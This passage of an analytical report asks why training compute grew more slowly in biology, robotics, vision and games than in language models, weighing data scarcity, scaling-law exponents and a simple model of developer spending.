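| July 2022 | ESM2-15B | 7.4e22 | Minerva | 2.7e24 | 36-fold |
| July 2023 | xTrimoPGLM | 6.2e23 | GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | 34-fold |
| June 2024 | ESM3 | 1.1e24 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0e25 | 45-fold |

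Biology was catching up very fast until May 2021, which is also Epoch AI's best estimate of when training compute growth slowed for protein language models, with an interval from December 2020 to October 2022. At that point ProtBERT-BFD was still 8-fold below GPT-3, and the gap widened to 45-fold over the next three years.

The last figure depends on a rough estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Sevilla said could be off by a factor of five. But Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released a month after ESM3, took 3.8e25 FLOP, still 35 times as much as ESM3. By February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, the largest biology runs used about a hundredth as much compute as frontier runs.

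Specialised protein models fit the account even less well, because their growth slowed while they were still far behind language models. Epoch AI dates the slowdown to May 2022. The largest on the list at that point was AlphaFold-Multimer, which predicts the structures of protein complexes and took 4.4e21 FLOP to train. Google's language model PaLM, released the month before, took about 570 times as much.

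A defender of the account could reply that biology has its own, lower ceiling. Universities produce most biology models, and few have the budget of a large AI company. The table gives this some support, since the gap stayed between 34-fold and 45-fold from mid-2022 to mid-2024, as it would if biology had reached a lower ceiling that was rising at about the same speed. But the only evidence for the height of that ceiling is the point at which growth slowed. A ceiling inferred this way would fit any slowdown, and someone would still have to explain why it was so low.

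Neither hardware nor the developer's overall budget can have limited the training compute of some of the largest biology models. Meta trained ESM2-15B, the largest biology model of its day. Two months earlier, it had released OPT-175B, a language model that took 4.3e23 FLOP to train, about six times as much. Meta could have trained a much larger protein model but chose not to. Chips have become far more plentiful since then. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 such runs a month. At that rate, the site could supply ESM3's training compute in less than two hours.

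Developers may have expected little benefit from a larger model. Epoch AI judges that the availability and quality of data hold biology back more than compute does. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives an example from genomics, where GPN-Star, a model with 200 million parameters, outperformed one with 40 billion.

### Domains that reached the ceiling and fell behind

Vision and games had also reached the ceiling. ResNeXt-101 held the record for training compute in 2018, and AlphaStar held it at the end of 2019. On the catch-up account, both domains could have kept growing as fast as the frontier, but they fell behind. Language was the only other domain that had reached the ceiling by 2020, and it stayed there.

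In 2025, the largest robotic manipulation models still used only about a hundredth of the training compute of frontier models. This is the same gap as in the worked example, so they had room to grow at 9.5x per year or more, but their compute has grown only about as fast as the frontier's.

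## Does the supply of training data explain the differences?

Training compute in biology and robotics could have grown faster than it did. A shortage of data might have held it back, because a larger training run is worth paying for only if the model has enough data to learn from. Some domains have far less data than others. Public human-written text amounts to hundreds of trillions of tokens, but scientists have determined only about 200,000 protein structures by experiment.

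### How data limit useful compute

The formula C ≈ 6ND leaves two ways to spend more compute: a larger model (N) or more tokens (D). With a fixed set of data, a developer can only enlarge the model or go over the same data again, and both bring smaller and smaller gains. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find the best balance. For text, they found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Setting N = D/20 gives

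C ≈ 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3·D².

One trillion tokens are enough to train a model efficiently with up to about 3e23 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-3. A developer can use more compute on the same data, but each additional FLOP then reduces the error by less than it would with more data.

Because D is squared, compute can grow faster than data, though not by much when data grow slowly. If data grow 20 per cent a year, the ceiling rises by 1.2², or 1.44x. Compute that grows 5x per year needs data that grow about 2.2x. The main biological databases grew far more slowly than that between 2022 and 2023, according to Epoch AI:

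| Database | Contents | Growth in a year | Growth in compute it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBank | DNA sequences | 31% | 1.7x |
| MGnify | Protein sequences from environmental samples | 20% | 1.4x |
| UniRef50 | Groups of similar protein sequences | 15% | 1.3x |
| UniProtKB | Protein sequences with annotations | 6.7% | 1.1x |
| Protein Data Bank | Experimentally determined structures | 6.5% | 1.1x |

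The last column assumes that developers already use everything in the database, that they train on it only once, that new entries are as useful for training as old ones, and that the ratio for text also holds for biology. The first assumption matters most. Developers who use only a tenth of their data can increase compute 100-fold before they run out, so it may be years before slow growth in a database limits them.

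Training on the same data more than once also raises the ceiling. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that language models learn almost as much from up to four passes over the same text as from an equal amount of new text. Further passes add less and less, and eventually nothing. Four passes multiply D by four and the ceiling by 16. That gain comes only once, and if compute grew 5x per year, developers would use it up in less than two years.

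### Why text has not held language models back

Developers of language models could increase their data quickly because the text already existed. Dividing training compute by six times the number of parameters gives the number of tokens a model processed, which is about 300 billion for GPT-3 in 2020 and about 16 trillion for Llama 3.1-405B in 2024. The number of tokens rose 53-fold in about four years, while parameters slightly more than doubled. At 6.5 per cent a year, the Protein Data Bank would have grown by about 30 per cent over the same period.

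The supply of human-written text cannot keep up with the growth of language models' training data forever. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for the value of repeated passes. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continue, Villalobos and colleagues expect language models to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly sooner if developers train smaller models on more tokens per parameter than usual.

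With 300 trillion tokens, the formula gives a ceiling of 2.7e28 FLOP, about 54 times the compute used to train Grok 4 in 2025. If training compute grows 5x per year, the largest models would reach that ceiling around the start of 2028. The ends of the interval give dates in the second half of 2026 and the middle of 2029.

Some researchers thought training data was already running short. Kahn (2025), in *Biotech startup Profluent says it has discovered AI ‘scaling laws’*, reports that many leading laboratories acknowledged smaller gains from larger pretraining runs in 2024, and that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, blamed a lack of data. Even if data was short, training compute kept growing. Grok 4 took 13 times as much compute to train as Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta had released a year earlier. Developers can also use compute for reinforcement learning, which needs little new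 text.

### Robot data come one episode at a time

Language models can train on text that people wrote for other purposes, but a robot's training data rarely exist until someone sets out to collect them. To learn to fold a shirt, a robot needs records that match what its cameras saw with the commands its motors received. These records usually come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task. Each attempt, or episode, takes as long as the task itself, and afterwards someone has to return the shirt to its starting position. Doubling the rate of collection takes roughly twice as many robots and operators.

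A robot that records ten actions per second would need 10^11 seconds to record a trillion actions. Collecting that many in a year would take about 3,200 robots running day and night, with no pauses to reset the scene. An action is not equivalent to a token of text. Camera images also add information, but successive images of the same scene are nearly identical.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest manipulation models use about 1 per cent as much compute as frontier models, based on a comparison of two fitted trend lines. The actual gap in 2025 was wider. All six manipulation models from 2025 in Epoch AI's data fall below the manipulation trend line, and the table compares them with Grok 3, the largest model of any kind at the time, at 3.5e26 FLOP.

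| Manipulation model | Released | FLOP | Share of Grok 3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict1-7B, fine-tuned for robot control | June 2025 | 1.4e24 | 0.4% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | June 2025 | 5.8e23 | 0.2% |
| GR00T-N1 | March 2025 | 1.4e23 | 0.04% |
| Helix | February 2025 | 8.8e22 | 0.03% |
| π0.5 | April 2025 | 6.1e22 | 0.02% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | June 2025 | 2.3e22 | 0.007% |

Epoch AI argues that the gap probably reflects limits on how well developers can use compute, because many of the best manipulation models come from laboratories, such as Google DeepMind and Meta, that also train much larger models. Epoch AI names scarce data as a key constraint and says robot hardware may be another.

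The evidence that data supply explains the differences is mostly expert opinion. Epoch AI relied on private correspondence with roboticists and on public commentary, including a 2024 conference talk that compared the largest public robot datasets with the text used to train GPT-2. The robot datasets were far smaller, even though GPT-2 dates from 2019 and one of the datasets, Open X-Embodiment, pools data from dozens of laboratories. The comparison shows that robot data are scarce, but not how much compute developers would use if they had more data. Robots also have to react within a fraction of a second, which favours small models whatever the supply of data.

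Developers are trying to get around the shortage of robot data with videos of people, simulators and world models, which predict how a scene will change. Videos do not record motor commands, and simulators reproduce friction and contact imperfectly. World models can generate more data, but they take a lot of compute to train. NVIDIA used its Cosmos world models to make training data for GR00T-N1, and the largest Cosmos model took about 3e24 FLOP, roughly 20 times GR00T-N1's own total. Epoch AI's robotics figures exclude the compute for Cosmos, so they understate how much compute developers use when they generate their own data.

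A shortage of robot data is harder to reconcile with compute growth of 4.5x per year, which would require data to more than double annually. Excluding the borrowed language and vision models, however, compute seems to have grown only about 2.3x per year. At the text ratio, data would then need to grow about 1.5x per year, which is more consistent with collecting it by hand.

### Protein structures are scarce, but predictions are not

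Determining a protein's structure takes laboratory work such as X-ray crystallography or cryo-electron microscopy. Epoch AI counted 213,000 experimentally determined structures in the Protein Data Bank, compared with about 7 billion known protein sequences. Growth of 6.5 per cent a year in the number of structures would support compute growth of only about 1.1x per year. This fits the slowdown in specialised protein models, whose training compute has grown 2.2x per year since May 2022 (the low end of the estimate's interval is 1.1x).

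The text formula does not show how high the ceiling on compute is, though. If an average entry has 500 amino acids, the whole Protein Data Bank holds about 100 million, which by that formula would support only 3e15 FLOP. AlphaFold 2 used a million times as much and was very successful. A model can learn far more from a structure than from a passage of text of the same length, because 500 amino acids form nearly 125,000 pairs, each with a distance to predict. AlphaFold 2 also learned from the sequences of related proteins. The shortage of data may still limit compute.

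Developers have added to the supply of experimental data by training on predictions. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offers more than 260 million predicted structures, over 1,000 times the number of experimentally determined structures counted by Epoch AI. ESMFold2, a structure predictor from the biomedical research organisation Biohub, was trained partly on structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, according to Latent Space's *ESM*. Such data carry over the first model's errors and are least useful where that model is weak. For example, AlphaFold tends to do poorly on antibodies because they mutate too quickly to leave the families of related sequences it relies on.

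ESMFold2 also compensates for the scarcity of known protein structures by using sequence data. According to Biohub's *ESMC-6B-hf*, it builds on ESMC 6B, a protein language model that took 2.4e23 FLOP to train, about six times as much as AlphaFold 3. Biohub (2026) reports that ESMFold2 predicts how antibodies bind to their targets more accurately than AlphaFold 3, even without the related sequences that AlphaFold uses. The scarcity of structures can therefore explain why specialised models stayed small, but it doesn't imply that more compute is useless for structure prediction.

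### Protein sequences ran short, then became plentiful

Protein sequences are much easier to obtain, because researchers can infer them from DNA. The average sequence in large datasets has about 200 to 320 amino acids, so 7 billion sequences contain roughly 1.4 to 2.3 trillion tokens. The text formula gives a ceiling of 6e23 to 1.5e24 FLOP for one pass through that data. Training took 6.2e23 FLOP for xTrimoPGLM and 1.1e24 for ESM3, so the largest protein models appear to have used about as much compute as the data allowed.

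That agreement is misleading, because neither model used the whole stock. The next table applies the formula to the distinct tokens in each model's training set. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) gives 771 billion tokens for ESM3. *Introducing ProGen3* (2025) gives 1.1 trillion for ProGen3, a protein language model from the biotechnology company Profluent. The compute for ProGen3 is an upper limit, because the model uses only some of its 46 billion parameters for each token.

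| Model | Year | Distinct tokens | Ceiling for one pass | Training compute | Compute as a multiple of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2-15B | 2022 | 20 billion | 1.2e20 | 7.4e22 | 600 |
| xTrimoPGLM | 2023 | 200 billion | 1.2e22 | 6.2e23 | 50 |
| ESM3 | 2024 | 771 billion | 1.8e23 | 1.1e24 | 6 |
| ProGen3 | 2025 | 1.1 trillion | 3.6e23 | under 4.1e23 | about 1 or less |

ESM2-15B was trained far past the compute ceiling set by its data. Even four passes over the data would have supported only about 2e21 FLOP, and Meta trained the ESM2 models for around 45 passes. *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that going from 3 billion to 15 billion parameters improved ESM2 only marginally. Meta therefore had a reason not to train a larger protein model, although it had the chips.

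Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of repeating data by training models with 150 million and 3 billion parameters on a standard set of 15 billion amino acids, going over it about 13 times. The larger model gained less than expected from its size when trained to predict the next amino acid. When trained to fill in masked amino acids, it overfitted badly, memorising the training set and becoming worse at predicting proteins it had not seen. Masked training makes memorising easier because the model sees the sequence on both sides of each gap.

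Cheng and colleagues then added metagenomic sequences, which researchers obtain by sequencing all the DNA in a sample of soil, seawater or other material. The new set held 194 billion distinct amino acids, and the overfitting disappeared. Protein language models had thus run short of data, which fits the timing of the slowdown that Epoch AI dates to between late 2020 and late 2022. Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024) likewise found in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* that larger protein models brought diminishing returns and that training loss plateaued.

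The experiments also show that 20 tokens per parameter is not a general rule. From about 260 training runs, Cheng and colleagues estimated how the best number of tokens grows with compute:

- for predicting the next amino acid, D grows as C^0.421;
- for filling in masked amino acids, D grows as C^0.230.

For text, the exponent is about 0.5. Inverting these formulas shows how fast compute can grow for a given growth in data. If data grow 20 per cent a year, the ceiling on compute is multiplied each year by 1.2^(1/0.421), or 1.5, for next-token models and by 1.2^(1/0.230), or 2.2, for masked ones. The second figure is within the interval of 2.0x to 6.0x a year for protein language models since May 2021, so on this estimate even slow growth in the databases could support the slower end of the measured trend.

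These formulas become unreliable at larger scales. The runs behind them used at most 1e21 FLOP, about a thousandth of ESM3's total, and no more than 200 billion tokens. The masked exponent is so small that a modest error in it would greatly change the ceiling. Within the tested range, Cheng and colleagues showed that the balance between model size and training tokens matters. They used the same compute as two existing models to train larger ones on fewer tokens, and got better results.

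### More protein data did not bring much larger runs

If data had been the main limit, compute should have jumped once developers began using metagenomic sequences. It did rise at first, from ESM2-15B to xTrimoPGLM and ESM3. But the number of distinct tokens rose about 55-fold between ESM2-15B and ProGen3, while the compute used in the largest training run in the table rose only 15-fold.

ESMC is a clearer example. Its training data contained about 2.5 billion groups of similar sequences, most of them metagenomic. In *ESM Cambrian*, Biohub reports that returns did not diminish up to 6 billion parameters, the largest size tested, and says it expects further scaling to help. The version with 600 million parameters performed nearly as well as ESM2-15B with less than a third of the compute. Yet the largest ESMC model used only about a fifth of the compute of ESM3, which the same team had released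 in 2024. In Latent Space's *ESMFold2*, a podcast episode from May 2026, Biohub's head of science Alex Rives said that the team had trained ESMC a little over a year earlier. Biohub was still presenting it as the best protein language model, so the team had apparently not rushed to train a larger one.

Profluent's chief executive, Ali Madani, says that developers are not close to exhausting the supply of protein data. In April 2025, he told Kahn that Profluent had access to databases of about 80 billion sequences and expected to double that soon. If all 80 billion were distinct and as long as those in ProGen3's training set, they would contain about 26 trillion tokens, enough for a training run of up to 2e26 FLOP.

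Profluent sells protein design, so it has a commercial interest in this view. The 80 billion proteins also probably include many duplicates. When Rives's team combined the world's largest protein databases, it got 6.8 billion non-redundant proteins, and Profluent kept only 3.4 billion for ProGen3. If a tenth of the 80 billion were distinct, the ceiling would be about 2e24 FLOP, only twice the compute used to train ESM3, though four passes over the data would raise it to more than 3e25 FLOP.

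The quality of protein data may matter more than the quantity. According to Epoch AI, most metagenomic entries are missing one end of the protein, and few describe the protein's function in detail. Biohub cut the metagenomic share of ESMC's training data from 64 per cent to 37.5 per cent for the last third of training. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) notes that harder biological tasks require more richly labelled data, which come from experiments as slow as determining structures. A developer could therefore have trillions of amino acids to train on and still lack the data that would make a larger model more useful.

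Protein sequences can also be used to train general models. All public sequences together would make up only a modest part of a large language model's training data, and *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) presents evidence that Anthropic has already included such data.

### Growth also stopped where data were plentiful

DNA data is even less scarce than protein sequences. Epoch AI notes that Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters. The institute trained it on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. That comes to about 2.2e24 FLOP, twice ESM3's total but less than a tenth of the 2.6e25 that the text formula allows for one pass over that much data. The best ratio of data to parameters may be different for DNA, but the number of letters did not obviously limit Evo 2's training compute.

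Games are the clearest evidence against the idea that data supply explains the differences. The developers of AlphaGo Zero could generate as many training games as they were willing to compute. If data supply determined how long growth lasted, training compute should have kept growing longer in games than in any other domain, but it stopped growing after AlphaStar in 2019. A shortage of pictures is just as unlikely to have ended the growth in training compute for separate vision models, because developers went on to train general models on pictures as well as text.

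## Do scaling-law exponents explain the differences?

Developers of game-playing and DNA models had enough data to keep increasing compute, so something else probably held them back. Perhaps extra compute no longer improved their models much. A scaling law's exponent measures how quickly error falls as compute grows. With an exponent of 0.05, halving the reducible error takes about a million times as much compute, but with 0.3 it takes only ten times as much. If developers buy more compute where it reduces error faster, the domains with the largest exponents should use the most compute or increase it fastest.

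### Exponents measured in several domains

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), from the Chinese company Baidu, reports the first large comparison. The team used about 50 years of GPU time to train models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They split each training set into subsets, each about twice the size of the last, searched for the best model size for each subset, and fitted a power law to the results. Their exponents therefore show how error falls with more data, not with more compute.

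| Task | Measure of error | Exponent for data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, by word | Cross-entropy | 0.066 | 36,000x |
| Language modelling, by character | Cross-entropy | 0.094 | 1,600x |
| Translation | Share of tokens wrong | 0.128 | 225x |
| Speech recognition | Share of characters wrong | 0.30 | 10x |
| Image classification | First guess wrong | 0.31 | 9x |
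| Image classification | Cross-entropy | 0.35 | 7x |
| Image classification | All of first five guesses wrong | 0.49 | 4x |

Cross-entropy is the loss that language models are trained to reduce. The last column assumes that the error has no floor.

The gap between the language and image exponents remains after a rough conversion from data to compute. For word-level language models, the best model size grew as the 0.69 power of the data. If compute is proportional to model size times data, it grew as the 1.69 power of the data, so dividing the data exponent of 0.066 by 1.69 gives a compute exponent of about 0.04. The same calculation for image classifiers, using cross-entropy, gives about 0.22.

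Henighan and colleagues measured the exponent for compute directly and found a similar ranking. The exponent was 0.048 for language and between 0.10 and 0.19 for images, video, captioned pictures and mathematics problems.

Taken at face value, these results are the opposite of what the explanation implies. Language has the smallest exponent in both studies, yet its training compute grew fastest after 2017 and is now the highest. Speech recognition and image classification have exponents several times larger, yet the largest separate models in both domains now use thousands of times less training compute than the largest general models. However, these results count against the explanation only if the exponents are comparable.

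### How the error floor changes the exponent

Henighan and colleagues fitted an irreducible error, a floor below which loss cannot fall, for every domain except language. Their language results came from GPT-3 and smaller models in the same family, whose loss showed no sign of levelling off, so they could not estimate a floor. The exponent for language therefore describes the whole loss, while the other exponents describe only the part above the floor.

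The next table uses their fitted formulas to show what happens when compute rises from one petaflop-day to ten.

| Data | Exponent | Loss at 1 petaflop-day | Fall in reducible error | Fall in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 0.17 | 0.29 | 32% | 17% |
| Language | 0.048 | 2.57 | unknown | 10% |
| Video | 0.14 | 1.17 | 28% | 5% |
| Images generated from captions | 0.15 | 2.06 | 29% | 2% |
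| Images, 32 by 32 pixels | 0.10 | 2.35 | 21% | 1.3% |
| Images, 16 by 16 pixels | 0.16 | 2.70 | 31% | 0.6% |
| Images, 8 by 8 pixels | 0.19 | 3.16 | 35% | 0.4% |

Measured by total loss, extra compute improves language models more than any others except mathematics models. Models of the smallest images have the largest exponent but improve the least, because nearly all the error that compute can remove is already gone.

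Total loss is also the wrong measure. When Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned their image models to classify pictures, classification kept improving with model size along a power law, even at sizes where the loss from generating pictures had begun to flatten. Much of a model's usefulness seems to come from removing the last small part of the reducible error.

The same measurements can give exponents that differ severalfold, depending on the choice of floor. Suppose that tenfold compute lowers a model's loss from 2.6 to 2.4. With no floor, the exponent is log₁₀(2.6/2.4), or 0.035. With a floor of 1.0, the reducible error falls from 1.6 to 1.4 and the exponent is 0.058. With a floor of 1.8, it falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the exponent is 0.125.

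Newer studies do fit a floor for language and find much larger exponents. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, trained models on text and pictures together and found that the text loss fell with an exponent of 0.198 towards a floor of 1.83. The exponent was the same when they replaced the pictures with blank padding. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, found a text exponent of about 0.097 in similar models.

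Other studies report separate exponents for model size and data, α_N and α_D. When developers split compute between the two in the best way, both parts of the error shrink together, and the exponent for compute is

α = α_N·α_D / (α_N + α_D).

The study by Muennighoff and colleagues on repeated text gives exponents of 0.35 for both model size and data, which implies 0.175 for compute. Estimates for language that include a floor on the loss thus run from about 0.10 to 0.20, almost exactly the range Henighan and colleagues found for images. Most of the apparent gap between language and the other domains came from differences in curve fitting.

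Exponents alone do not show which model gains more from added compute, so *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) compares the slopes of the fitted curves at chosen amounts of compute. The fit can be unstable even within one set of results. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), the best fit to the data of Hoffmann and colleagues depends noticeably on the range of models included.

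A model's design can also change the exponent. Hestness and colleagues found that better designs lowered the error but didn't make it fall faster. For example, two quite different networks for modelling words had almost the same exponent. Chen, Ni and colleagues found the same for text but not for images. They compared models that process images with a separately pretrained network to models that learn from raw pixels. The raw-pixel models started with a higher loss on captions and other text accompanying images, but their loss fell faster. Extrapolating the curves, the researchers expect the raw-pixel models to catch up at about 6e21 FLOP (80 per cent interval 4e21 to 1e22). If so, the exponent in vision depends partly on how much a model has learned before the measured training begins.

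Papers on models for text and pictures often report how the optimal number of training tokens grows with compute (C), as Cheng and colleagues did for proteins. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) reports that it grows as C^0.63 for vision and C^0.53 for language. With 1,000 times the compute, a developer would need about 78 times the data for vision and 39 times for language. These exponents matter where data are scarce, but they do not measure how much the error falls. The estimates also differ more between studies than between domains. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the exponent for text at only about 0.35.

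### Slow gains from speech, fast gains in robotics

Text and speech can express the same sentences, so comparing them is close to a controlled experiment. In *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, Cuervo and Marxer (2024) trained more than 50 models, with up to 823 million parameters, to continue recorded speech without using any text. They tested how well the models could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and right story endings from wrong ones. They then compared the results with those of Pythia, a family of text models. Accuracy rose as a power of compute until it began to level off.

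| Test | Exponent, text | Exponent, speech | Compute speech needs to match a tenfold increase for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical or ungrammatical sentence | 0.066 | 0.021 | 1,400x |
| Right ending or one from another story | 0.039 | 0.025 | 36x |
| Right ending or a plausible wrong one | 0.046 | 0.017 | 500x |

Cuervo and Marxer conclude that linguistic skill grows up to three orders of magnitude more slowly with compute in speech models than in text models. That figure applies to a tenfold increase in text compute. On the grammar test, a speech model would need to increase its compute about ninefold to match what a text model gains from a doubling.

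They suspected that the models could not take in enough speech at once to follow a story, so they tried merging the speech tokens into longer ones, but this made scaling worse. The exponent fell from 0.25 to 0.15 for model size and from 0.24 to 0.16 for data, which lowers the implied exponent for compute from 0.12 to 0.08. The recordings were the same, so the way a developer encodes the data can change the exponent as much as switching domains does.

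These results might help explain why nobody has trained an enormous language model on speech alone. They have little bearing on speech recognition, for which Hestness and colleagues found one of the steeper curves in their study. A recogniser only has to work out which words someone said, while a speech language model has to learn grammar and common sense from sound. Records that label both as speech combine two tasks with very different returns to scale.

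The evidence for robotics is broad but limited. In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) searched 327 papers for experiments that varied data, model size or compute. They fitted a power law to the error rate in each experiment with at least three measurements. The average exponent was 0.276 for data (131 experiments), 0.246 for model size (34) and 0.141 for compute (24). They conclude that performance improves notably faster with scale in robotics than in language.

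The figure for compute is weak evidence because all 24 experiments come from a single paper, none used more than 1.1e19 FLOP, and 20 of them concern fine-tuning. Sartor and Thompson report that pretraining scales better, with an average of 0.304 compared with 0.109 for fine-tuning. But the four pretraining experiments have exactly the same average, median and interval as the four experiments on kitchen tasks, so they are almost certainly the same four. It is therefore unclear whether the higher average is due to pretraining or to the kitchen tasks.

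The averages also leave out the roughly 13 per cent of experiments whose exponents fell outside the range from 0 to 1, including any in which more resources made the robot worse. The comparison with language uses two different measures, the failure rate of robots on tasks and the cross-entropy of language models. Even if the conclusion were right, it would make the low level of compute in robotics harder to explain, because developers would be passing up unusually good returns.

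### Errors on different scales

Cross-entropy, word error rate and task success measure different things, and one can improve quickly while another barely changes. In the work of Hestness and colleagues, the same image classifiers, trained on the same pictures, have an exponent of 0.31 if only the first guess counts and 0.49 if any of the first five counts. That difference is larger than the whole range that Henighan and colleagues found between domains. Hestness and colleagues add that the exponent for cross-entropy cannot be compared directly with either, because cross-entropy has no upper limit, while an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

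Losses on different kinds of data are hard to compare even when all of them are measured as cross-entropy, because cross-entropy is an average per token, and a token may be part of a word, a character in a mathematics problem or the amount of red in one pixel. A fall of 0.1 in the loss on one kind of data has no fixed equivalent on another. In *Meta-Scaling Laws*, Han, Saria and colleagues (2026) tested language, vision, speech and medical data in one framework and still think losses from different kinds of data probably can't be compared.

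They could compare the same data before and after a change. The exponents stayed nearly the same when they re-encoded the input without losing information, but the curves flattened when they destroyed information. In one experiment, models predicted from vital signs whether a patient would die in hospital. As added noise cut the surviving information about the outcome from 75 to 25 per cent, the exponent for data fell from 0.28 to 0.19 and the floor rose. A domain with noisier records may therefore have a smaller exponent, even if the underlying problem is no harder. Merging speech tokens into longer ones, as Cuervo and Marxer did, loses no information but changes what the model has to predict, so their result does not contradict this one.

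### Why exponents might differ

One theory ties the exponent to the dimension of the data, d, which is the number of independent ways the data vary. A photograph of a face contains thousands of numbers, but faces vary in far fewer ways, such as pose, lighting and expression. Suppose a model with N parameters can divide the possible inputs into about N small regions and learn one good answer for each. The width of a region is then about N^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many parameters. If the loss falls with the square of the width, it falls as N^(−2/d), so the exponent for model size is 2/d. Data that vary in more ways therefore need more parameters for the same improvement.

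*The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) applies this formula in reverse to published exponents and obtains the highest dimension for language, followed by video and then mathematics. It treats the results as order-of-magnitude estimates. Even the ranking is doubtful, because the exponents for model size in Henighan and colleagues' study give a dimension of about 29 for language, 12 for mathematics and 8 for video, which puts video lowest.

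The theory also has a counterexample. In modular addition, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 9 plus 5 makes 2. According to *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026), the dimension of these data is undefined, yet a standard method of estimating it still gives a plausible number. The fitted exponent changes by about half from one clock size to another, and the theory does not explain why.

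Another family of theories starts from how often patterns occur. Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns separate patterns, the most useful first. Suppose the kth most common pattern has a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)). After the model has learned the first n patterns, the frequencies of the rest add up to roughly n^(−a)/a, so the error falls as a power law in n with exponent a. The error falls quickly when a few patterns cover nearly everything, because a is then large, and slowly when the data have a long tail of rare names, facts and phrases, as text does.

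In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues tested a related idea on real text. They measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as the tokens get further apart, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the context grows. From these two statistics alone, they predicted how fast the loss would fall with more data, and the predictions closely matched the results from models they trained on two text datasets. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) instead traces the exponent to redundancy in the data. If any of these accounts is right, exponents could differ between domains for reasons that developers cannot change.

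Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents hardly depend on the data at all. In their theory, three general features of present language models set them:

- because of the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities, one part of the error falls as the cube root of training time;
- because a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions to hold them, a second part falls in inverse proportion to its width;
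- because its layers average out one another's errors, a third part falls in inverse proportion to its depth.

Together these give an exponent of 1/3 for both data and model size, and therefore 1/6 (about 0.167) for compute. The data affect only the constant B, which sets the size of the error.

The prediction agrees well with three families of language models. It is also close to the exponents that Henighan and colleagues found for video, mathematics and captioned pictures, but not to the 0.10 they found for images of 32 by 32 pixels. Liu and Gore tested it only on language. They suggest that theories based on the data may be right about early training, when a model's predictions are still vague, and that their own theory may be right about later training. If they are right, the exponents are the same across domains and cannot explain why compute grew at different rates.

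### What an exponent implies for spending

Even if exponents did differ, compute would not necessarily grow faster where they are larger. A simple model of a developer's decision illustrates why, but it is not an estimate of what any developer does.

Suppose that each unit of error costs the developer V in lost value, and each FLOP costs p. A training run with compute C leaves a reducible error of B·C^(−α), so the total cost is

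V·B·C^(−α) + p·C.

The irreducible error costs the same whatever the developer does, so it drops out. The total is lowest where one more FLOP saves exactly as much as it costs:

α·B·V·C^(−α−1) = p.

Solving for C gives the best amount of compute:

C* = (αBV/p)^(1/(1+α)).

If V/p grows by a factor of g each year, because better models become more valuable or chips become cheaper, then C* grows by a factor of g^(1/(1+α)) each year. The next table uses g = 5.

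| Exponent α | Growth in C* per year |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.6x |
| 0.1 | 4.3x |
| 0.2 | 3.8x |
| 0.3 | 3.4x |

A larger exponent leads to slower growth in training compute because compute reduces error quickly. After a few large runs, little error remains, so there is less reason to pay for the next one.

The exponent affects the level of compute more than its growth rate. Suppose two domains have exponents of 0.05 and 0.3. After a first training run, both have the same reducible error, and removing all of it would be worth 100 times what that run cost. By the formula, the developer in the domain with the small exponent should use 4.6 times the compute of the first run, and the developer in the other domain 13.7 times. That is a threefold difference in level, while their growth differs by a factor of only 1.3 per year. But the difference in growth compounds, and the domain with the small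 exponent overtakes the other within four years. The domains' ranking by compute can therefore change without a change in either scaling curve.

From 2017 to 2024, training compute grew about 9.5x per year for notable language models and around 4x for vision. Suppose that V/p grew equally fast in both areas and that the exponent for language was 0.05. V/p must then have grown 9.5^1.05, or about 10.6x, per year. For vision compute to have grown only 4x per year, the exponent for vision would have to be about 0.7. The highest exponent that these studies support for vision is around 0.2, which would have slowed compute growth only to about 7x per year. If the exponent for language were larger, the exponent required for vision would be larger too.

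The constant B doesn't explain the differences in growth either. In the formula, doubling B has the same effect as doubling V, so a domain with a larger B uses more compute every year, but its compute grows no faster unless B itself keeps rising. In this model, large differences in growth have to come from V/p. With an exponent of 0.1, compute grows 5x per year only if V/p grows 5.9x. If chips give 35 per cent more computing for the money each year, as Sevilla estimates, the value of reducing error must grow about 4.4x per year for V/p to grow that fast.

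### When value depends on a threshold

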